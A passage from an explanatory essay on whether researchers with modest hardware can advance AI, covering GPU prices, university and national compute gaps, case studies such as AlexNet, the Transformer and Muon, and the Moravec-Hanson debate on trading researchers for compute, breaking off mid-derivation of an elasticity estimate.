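Gaming cards have become much more expensive since then. Nvidia launched its top model, the RTX 5090, at $1,999 in January 2025. The price is now about two and a half times as high, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Graphics card prices in general rose by 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, attributes the increases partly to the rising cost of video memory, which AI researchers need in large amounts.

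Renting is often cheaper for a single experiment. In October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the lower price, the $5,000 cost of an RTX 5090 would cover about 1,800 hours on an H100. Training Pythia-1B on four rented H100s would take eight days and cost about $2,100, whereas buying a machine with four H100s cost $130,000 in 2024. Some hobbyists in rich countries could afford to rent for one or two such runs, but research usually takes many runs, including ones that fail.

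Gaming cards are also common in published research. Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, counts mentions of chips in AI papers in its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). For 2026, it projects about 6,600 mentions of the RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, compared with about 9,800 for the H100 and its successor, the H200.

### At universities

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and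 in academic chat groups, so researchers who were unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

In the same survey, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. This is partly because a university that keeps its GPUs busy saves money by owning them. A server with eight A100s, the data-centre GPU that came before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

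A larger study found the same typical number of GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Only about one in six papers gave the number of GPUs used, and the median among those was four. The published numbers are often too low. In the study's survey of 229 first authors, 46% of those whose answers could be compared with their papers said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said fewer. Some of the additional GPUs had run experiments that were left out of the final paper.

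Hardware is unevenly distributed even among published papers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that described their GPUs in enough detail, the best-equipped fifth had 84–90% of the total GPU power but received 27–32% of the citations. Researchers can therefore write influential papers without much hardware. But citations reflect what other researchers found useful, which may differ from what makes frontier models better.

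Computing hardware also varies widely among universities. Harvard's Kempner Institute has roughly 1,100 GPUs, and the university is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer.

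Students often have less access to computing hardware than researchers. American educators quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that researchers use most of the time on university supercomputers. Many teachers turn to Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines through a web browser, but experts considered it inadequate for advanced projects. Such a shortage could keep people from becoming researchers, and surveys of working researchers would not include them.

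Research money is becoming more concentrated too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) covers research spending at 57 US computing departments that award PhDs. In the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. These totals cover all computing research, and much of the money pays for people rather than machines. But a department with a growing budget can more easily buy GPUs and hire the staff to run them.

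### The gap between companies and universities

Universities used to train many of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models, chosen for being highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. It counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced 81% of large models in 2022.

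Companies have since kept their lead. They made more than 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*).

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Teams with a company researcher used hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as other teams. About 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but some had no more than academics did.

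These comparisons show that companies took over research that needs a lot of compute, but they don't show that universities fell behind because they lacked it. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for evidence of the cause. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won an image-recognition contest by a surprising margin, and researchers in many areas of AI then switched to this approach. Ahmed and Wahed treated the surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten of the conferences were on AI, which the switch affected strongly, and 47 covered other subjects, such as software engineering.

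They then estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the switch. Their method, generalised synthetic control, finds patterns in the other conferences that also match each AI conference before 2012, then extends those patterns to predict the numbers after 2012. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

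| Institutions | Change in papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 6 fewer |

A paper with authors from a company and a top university counts for both groups, and much of the companies' gain came from such collaborations. The lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than predicted, though not necessarily fewer than before. Ahmed and Wahed found no similar effect for large technology companies when they tested software engineering conferences or moved the date of the surprise to 2009. Both results make it more likely that the switch to GPU-trained neural networks caused the change.

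It is less clear that universities lost ground because they lacked GPUs. The success of neural networks also gave companies a commercial motive to hire researchers, whom they could offer higher salaries and private data. Ahmed and Wahed's measure of compute is a single figure for each year, based on the best-known models, so it can't show whether the universities that lost ground had fewer GPUs than the others. They did find that lower-ranked universities wrote less about GPUs and more about older methods and the cost of computing. Either a lack of hardware or a lack of staff who knew the new methods would explain this.

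Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across 25 areas of AI research, academic teams' share of papers fell most where words about large-scale computing became more common. This pattern could also have arisen because companies were drawn to the most profitable areas and brought their large machines with them.

The switch to GPUs mainly helped universities that were already at the top, whereas joining the BITNET computer network had helped middle-tier American universities work with the top ones. One difference is that someone had to pay for every GPU, while researchers could send email for almost nothing.

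### Between countries

Few public supercomputers anywhere are as large as the machines companies use. Air Street Press lists 200,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and 23,536 at JUPITER, a German public supercomputer that is one of the largest in Europe. Many researchers share a public supercomputer, so each gets only a small part.

Respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues described large differences between countries. One in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share a very large cluster, and Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that it would have 10,000 H100s. Another, in Oman, said that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. Two answers aren't enough to tell what is typical of a region, and the Middle East may soon have far more hardware. Humain, a Saudi company, has announced plans for up to 600,000 GPUs, but these may arrive late or not at all, and they may go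 to companies rather than researchers.

Government policy matters as well as income. Hao and colleagues found that the United States and China led in papers on large models despite very different average incomes. A country's income per person also did not consistently predict how many such papers received funding. China's government has given some of its research institutes enough compute to train large models, although US export rules now limit which chips Chinese organisations can get.

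In the poorest countries, someone without a funder cannot afford even the typical academic set-up. The World Bank counts a country as low-income if its national income is below about $1,200 per person a year. Renting four H100s for a week at $2.74 an hour each costs about $1,840. An RTX 5090 costs more than four years' average income, not including the rest of the computer or the electricity. These costs may help explain why the poorer half of the world still contributes only about 1% of NeurIPS papers, although their effect is hard to separate from that of gaps in training and salaries.

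### Shared public machines

Governments can lend researchers hardware that their universities could not buy. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

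Allen and Taufer warn that shared machines don't automatically reach the researchers who have the least computing power. Researchers from the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of America's national research computers between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities employ many of the people who need large computers, so the figures don't prove unfair treatment. But applying for computing time takes knowledge and effort, and a small college may have nobody to help researchers apply.

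Britain opened two supercomputers under a programme called the AI Research Resource. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that researchers at 43 universities used them for 414 projects. An official evaluation found that the machines had met demand so far, but it also found signs of a shortage as the government began giving start-ups time on them too. The government plans to make the programme twenty times as large by 2030.

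Other shared machines have become harder to use. Eight universities in northern England shared a GPU system called Bede until its funding ended in July 2026. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that six of them have paid to keep it running for another year, but outside users have lost their allocation. Demand for Bede's newest GPUs exceeds supply, while its V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017, are partly idle. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that, with public machines under pressure, some academics are turning to private companies for computing power.

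### More compute, but further behind

In absolute terms, access to computing has widened over the past few years. University researchers have faster GPUs, and public computing programmes have grown. Home users are an exception in 2026 because graphics card prices have risen, though they can still rent GPUs. But the companies that train leading models have expanded their computing power much faster, so most researchers have fallen further behind them.

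The median set-up in Chen and colleagues' papers could do 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost 14 times as much. The later figure is about the rated speed of four A100s. Over the same period, the total compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. At that rate, it would grow about 4,100-fold in five years.

The first figure measures speed and the second measures total compute, but they are comparable if researchers run their GPUs for the same number of days in both years. On that assumption, a typical researcher could do almost 14 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2020, but their compute relative to that of the notable models of the day fell to about one three-hundredth of its 2020 level.

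The result is rough, partly because far fewer papers described their GPUs in 2020 than in 2025, and the 2020 papers that did may not have been typical. It also depends heavily on the doubling time. Besiroglu and colleagues give an average of six months since the early 2010s, and at that rate the typical researcher would have fallen behind by a factor of about 75 instead of 300.

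## What have people with modest hardware contributed to AI?

Several methods behind modern AI began as experiments on a single machine with two to eight GPUs. Most of the people who did this work were trained researchers at universities or large companies, but a few worked alone in their free time.

### AlexNet, the Transformer and FlashAttention

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 image-recognition contest and pushed AI research towards GPUs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Training took five to six days and about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, an amount of computation that a single H100 could now do in about 20 minutes.

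This case comes close to fitting the argument about cheap computing, since any hobbyist could have bought the same two cards. But Krizhevsky's co-authors were Ilya Sutskever, who had trained in the same research group, and Geoffrey Hinton, who led the group and had worked on neural networks for more than thirty years. They also relied on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that another university team had spent years putting together. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

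The Transformer, published in 2017, is the design behind almost all of today's language models. Earlier models mostly read a text one token at a time. A Transformer uses an operation called attention to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, and a GPU can do many of these comparisons at once. The inventors trained each model on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, whose combined rated speed is less than a tenth of one H100's. Their standard model took 12 hours to train and their largest took three and a half days. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training all the models in the paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about 28 hours, for roughly $76 at the rental price of October 2026.

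The Transformer's eight inventors developed it at Google, one of them as a student intern. Google had many machines like the one they used to train it. Their paper credits one author with testing countless variants of the model, so the reported experiments were only part of the work. All eight later left Google, mostly to start companies such as Cohere and Character.AI.

FlashAttention (2022) came mainly from Stanford University. Attention produces a table with a row and a column for every token, so the table for a passage of 10,000 tokens has 100 million entries. GPUs spent much of their time copying these tables to and from their main memory. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student, and four colleagues split the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's smaller, much faster memory, so the GPU never has to write out the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding, and the GPU computes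 it faster. Barnett estimates that the team's hardware was about as fast as eight A100s. Meta used the method in Llama 3, its open-weight model of 2024.

### A contest that amateurs can enter

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, published code that trained a language model with 124 million parameters in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan turned this into a public race, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Entrants must match the original model's accuracy as fast as they can on the same type of machine, and repeat the run often enough to show that the result isn't luck. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes.

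A three-minute run costs about $1.10 in rented GPU time. Even with several minutes of preparation before each run, an entrant could try more than a thousand ideas for the price of one top gaming card.

The best-known result of the contest is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule for changing a model's weights at each training step. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts every weight separately. Muon treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix, or table of numbers. Any change G to this matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and S gives the strength of the change along each one. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which makes the change equally strong in every direction. Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon applies a polynomial formula five times, which brings most of the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1. In October 2024, Muon cut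 the contest record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

Jordan had developed parts of Muon during an earlier race to train image classifiers. A key mathematical step came from a draft paper by MIT researcher Jeremy Bernstein and by Laker Newhouse. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released the method as free code, with an article on Jordan's website. Jordan is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026).

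Larry Dial was much more of an outsider. Dial had a job outside AI, had been looking at language models for only six months, and had no colleagues, teachers or friends in the field. The record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, mostly because of ideas Dial had in spare time, as Dial (2025) explains in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The contest made up for some of this lack of experience and contacts, because Dial could see within minutes whether an idea worked. Dial called the improvements "pretty surface level" and expected the leading laboratories to be well ahead.

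The contest's ideas have made small models much cheaper to train. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about three hours on eight H100s for $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Training GPT-2 had originally cost about $43,000. Karpathy said many of the latest improvements came from Jordan's contest, though faster chips account for part of the saving.

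OpenAI has since used a similar contest to find staff. In Parameter Golf, entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes along with its code. More than 1,000 people took part, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The company offered $1 million in computing credits and planned to hire a few junior researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*. Such a contest can help a self-taught programmer get a job at a laboratory with far more compute.

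Amateurs now compete with AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the race in which entrants may change little except the optimiser. The best human entry reached the target in 2,990 training steps, and an agent reached it in 2,930. Together the agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $38,000 even at the H100's lower price. They were good at tuning and combining published methods, but they failed to beat the baseline when Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas. In June 2026 an AI system from another company, Recursive, cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds, according to Wang (2026). Anyone who can pay for enough agents and GPUs can now find the kind of small improvements that an amateur could once find by patient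 trial and error.

### The compute behind 36 methods

Famous cases could be exceptions, so Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the methods in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the developers' detailed descriptions of these models and their predecessors to list 36 methods used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

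The amounts vary enormously. The table gives some of Barnett's totals and how long eight H100s, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would take to do the same work.

| Method | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
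| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for choosing a model's size | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several tokens ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | almost 4 years |

About half of the 36 methods took no more compute than training GPT-2, which eight H100s could do in about a week. About half were also developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s, but this result is less certain because 13 of the papers lack enough detail about the hardware. Of the other 23 methods, 14 were within this limit. Nine of the 13 unknown cases used so much compute that eight H100s would have needed more than seven months, so their inventors probably had more hardware. If the remaining four were within the limit, the total would be 18 of 36.

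Nine methods needed a negligible number of operations. Most are faster ways to do the same calculation, such as dividing a model among many GPUs, so a short test is enough to show that they work. But five of the nine used hardware equivalent to more than eight H100s, and one used the equivalent of about 480. A home computer can't run even a short test of a method for coordinating hundreds of GPUs.

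The compute needed for a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding methods that needed a negligible amount. The speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year, but computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending much more money on each method. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about ten years on eight H100s.

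The trend is discouraging for outsiders, since none of the eight methods from 2024 fits within GPT-2's training compute. But seven of the eight came from Meta or DeepSeek, which developed the two models. These companies naturally tested ideas at a size useful for their own products, and an outsider's idea from 2024 had little time to reach them. Muon, which Jordan's group developed that year on a single machine, appeared too late for Llama 3 and is not among the 36 methods. The growth also partly reflects how much compute researchers chose to use, and they might have managed with less.

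Other gaps make research look as if it needs less compute than it does. The totals leave out failed or unpublished experiments, the earlier research each method built on, and other teams' later tests of whether the method still worked in large models. They also omit methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret, which may have taken more compute. Barnett did not cover later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and on which companies now spend much more.

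Even the inexpensive research came mainly from institutions. Barnett attributes 29 of the methods to companies, seven to universities and none to independent researchers. Volunteers did help spread at least one method, rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in a text. A Chinese company developed the technique, and EleutherAI's volunteers tested it in 2021 and found that it made training 10–30% more efficient.

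### Why tests on small models can mislead

Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much each method helps. A new method's gain is the compute a model needs to reach a certain accuracy with the old method, divided by the compute it needs with the new one, so a gain of 2 means that the new method halves the compute.

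Researchers started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Each newer part gave a gain of less than 2x, including 1.44x for rotary embeddings and 1.17x for SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the main changes since 2017 gives 3.55x, but the changes together gave only 1.33x.

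The Transformer itself behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network which most language models used before 2017. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss because text is partly unpredictable, and they estimated this minimum at 1.9. The loss above that minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute.

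This difference in exponents means the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. The gain was about 8 for the weakest models compared and 29 for stronger ones. Extending the same curves to the compute of leading models gives a gain of about 77 in 2017 and 352 in 2023.

The gain from the Chinchilla scaling laws also depends on scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The OpenAI rule was wrong partly because the researchers' models were too small, which shows that even a well-equipped laboratory can draw the wrong conclusion from small tests.

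Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the largest scales, but less than 100 times more efficient for very small models. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain at the largest scales came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. The same published ideas therefore helped companies with large machines far more than people with small ones.

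The estimate for large models is very uncertain because it extends the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The measure leaves out some useful methods, including FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

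Someone who can test only small models could therefore discard a good idea because its advantage is tiny at that size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites research suggesting that this could happen with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives a constant gain of about 2, but two other studies found gains of 7 and 20 that kept growing with compute. Small tests could also favor an idea that does harm at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper in which removing low-quality text helped when compute was scarce but did harm when it was plentiful.

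A partial remedy is to test an idea at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, the ageing GPUs that are partly idle in the Bede system. They could see that the Transformer improved faster than the LSTM, but not precisely how large the difference would become.

### Who shows that a method matters?

Jordan's group could invent Muon on one machine, but other people had to show that it was useful in large models. Jordan began that work by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the contest's methods. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Jordan also admitted that some of the contest's tricks were unlikely to work at larger scales.

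The Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried Muon on much larger models and found that some weights kept growing, which could have limited the models' performance later in training. Moonshot solved this with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Srivastava (2025), who has set several of the contest's records, reports in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good at the contest's small scale. An entrant trying only to win would therefore have had good reason to leave out weight decay, even though large models needed it.

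Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and another Chinese company used it for GLM-4.5. PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's methods for setting the size of each step.

Researchers still disagree about how much Muon helps. Moonshot reported that it made training about twice as efficient. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and carefully tuned each one, including the old standard, according to arxiviq's summary of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the old standard in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, according to calwoo's notes in *Muon*. Settling the question for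 models a thousand times larger would take compute that only a few companies have.

The Transformer's inventors worked for a company that could build on their results, whereas an outsider has to wait for a laboratory to notice the idea and use its own compute to develop it.

How much an outsider's discovery changes when advanced AI arrives depends on how long the laboratories would have taken to find the same thing. Forethought argues that methods like the Transformer become harder to miss as compute grows, since by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. An outsider who found such a method early would have brought it forward, but probably not by long. Laboratories could more easily overlook a small improvement like Muon, which an outsider can test for a few dollars, but a small improvement also saves them less time.

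## Would many researchers with small computers achieve more than a few with large ones?

The roboticist Hans Moravec claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI research had stood still from 1960 to 1990, although researchers had more and more computers. The economist Robin Hanson asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) whether, if so, it would be better to dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

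### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). By this measure, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran on only about 1 MIPS. The pioneers of the 1950s had used some of the largest machines of their day, such as the IBM 704. Later, funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers used falling prices to buy cheaper computers rather than faster ones. In the early 1980s, 1 MIPS cost $100,000 as a Vax shared by a research group. A few years later it cost about $10,000 as a workstation for one person, and by 1990 it cost $1,000 as a personal computer.

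This history fits poorly with the argument about cheap computing. The price of 1 MIPS fell a hundredfold within a decade and far more people could do AI research, yet in Moravec's view the field made little progress. Progress picked up after 1990, when even the cheapest computers had 1 MIPS and researchers began to buy faster ones. The power available to each program then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. By then, programs could recognise speech and robots could drive across the country. In this account, cheap computing helped AI only once it gave each researcher a more powerful machine.

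Moravec's main evidence that hardware made the difference was chess. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout these decades. An IBM program from 1958 played very badly, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributed the improvement to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, so hardware may not explain all of the improvement.

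Hanson also objected that programs had improved along with hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they seemed to need so much computing power. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought a program mainly needed more knowledge, and faster computers might have helped little with those. Moravec replied that they had made "a giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes vast computing power as well as vast knowledge. Language models have since supported Moravec's view on this point, because they get their knowledge from training, which uses enormous amounts of compute, rather than from researchers who write it down.

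In the blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, Hanson later suggested why hardware might determine how fast people invent new algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow. Hanson noted that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware in many fields, which is odd because huge companies make the hardware while "many small artisans" make the algorithms. One explanation is that people always have plenty of decent ideas, and faster computers let them test more. Another is that they already know better algorithms that don't work on small machines. In both cases, society would gain more by paying for better hardware than for more research on algorithms.

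Based on the first explanation, Hanson predicted that methods that do many calculations at once would keep improving, while progress would slow for methods that do one calculation after another. Chips were getting better at the first kind of work but not much better at the second. The Transformer, which suits such chips, later replaced the LSTM. This fits the theory well, though one example can't prove it.

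### Dismissing most of the researchers

When Hanson asked about supercomputers, Moravec replied that moving the equipment of 99% of AI research sites to the remaining 1% would have given each remaining site 100 times the computing power. With power doubling every year, that would have put those sites about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still have had ten times as much computing power as before, so by Moravec's logic the plan would have sped up progress.

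Moravec also knew from experience that a large machine can be less useful than its size suggests. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer made of 4,096 small processors. The processors exchanged data so slowly that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two ordinary workstations could have provided. Researchers have since found much better ways to make many chips work together, including some of the methods in Barnett's catalogue.

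A few days later, Moravec compared the two options numerically. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does an ordinary workstation with support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the computing power that the same money buys doubles every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain. That is a million times the workstation's starting power, or about 20 doublings, so researchers with ordinary workstations would have to wait about 20 years. On a fixed budget of $200 million a year, dismissing some researchers would pay for larger machines for the rest, and each doubling of a machine's power would shorten the wait by a year.

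| Researchers | Computer for each, according to Moravec | Computer for each if all the freed money buys computers | Year in which AI arrives, according to Moravec | Years of research work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 times as powerful | 3 times | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 times | 15 times | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 times | 199 times | 14 | 140 |

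Moravec's figures are slightly too cautious because he passes on the dismissed researchers' computers to the remaining ten, but not their salaries. Ten researchers cost $1 million a year, which leaves $199 million for computers, or almost $20 million each instead of Moravec's $10 million. Spending the full $199 million would bring AI forward by up to one more year.

Moravec nevertheless rejected the plan because ten people would have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 people would otherwise make in 20 years. Evolution produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials, and he thought engineers were repeating much of that process. Hundreds of thousands of people had contributed to information technology, most of them in small ways, and many of their contributions had depended on luck. "Luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," he wrote. The ten researchers' AI would also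 cost $10 million a year to run at first, so most people would have to wait several more years to use it.

The plan looks even worse when we compare total computing. The budget is the same in every scenario, so on Moravec's figures ten researchers have no more computing power in a given year than 1,000 do. But the ten finish in year 14 and miss the last six years, when computers are by far the fastest. They would therefore have to make the same discoveries with about one sixty-fourth of the total computing and less than a hundredth of the research work. Their only advantage is that each has a more powerful machine. Dismissing the other researchers makes sense only if the discoveries depend on running very large programs and a few people can think of the right ones to run.

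Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given any number of researchers and amount of computing power. Hanson also noted that if people could be added without losing efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would expect that to work, because many discoveries build on earlier ones and people who start at the same time often duplicate one another's work.

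### A formula for people and machines

Economists often use the following production function when two inputs can partly replace each other:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the amount of research done per year, L is the number of researchers and K is the compute they have for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers count relative to compute. The number ρ sets how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

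If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so additional researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what more of the other can add, just as a shortage of lorries limits what more drivers can deliver. The next table shows the effect of adding researchers while total compute stays fixed, with a = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

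| σ | Research with 10 times the researchers | Research with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

At σ = 0.2, for example, ρ is −4, and having ten times the researchers multiplies research by (0.5 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.5)^(−1/4), or about 1.19. The first term is already close to zero, so even an unlimited number of researchers would add only about 19%. With ten times as much of both inputs, research grows tenfold whatever σ is.

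The argument about cheap computing depends on a high σ, because it is about adding many people whose own computers hardly change the world's total compute. Even at a low σ, though, researchers can be the bottleneck instead of compute. If a laboratory already has ten times as much compute as it can use well, hiring ten times as many researchers would raise its output more than eightfold at σ = 0.2. A beginner with a laptop would add far more by getting a job there than by staying at home.

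In Moravec's last scenario, the number of researchers falls from 1,000 to ten and total compute roughly doubles. According to the formula, the ten would do about 68% as much research in a given year as the original 1,000 if σ = 2.58, but only about 1% as much if σ = 0.2. Dismissing people would therefore reduce the field's output at either value. But the formula counts only total compute, so it leaves out any benefit of putting that compute in one large machine, which was the purpose of the plan.

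### How well do researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research to learn whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves by doing researchers' work while the amount of compute stayed fixed. The question about cheap computing is similar, since both concern a large increase in researchers without a matching increase in compute.

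They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory will use more compute per employee. The size of the change reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

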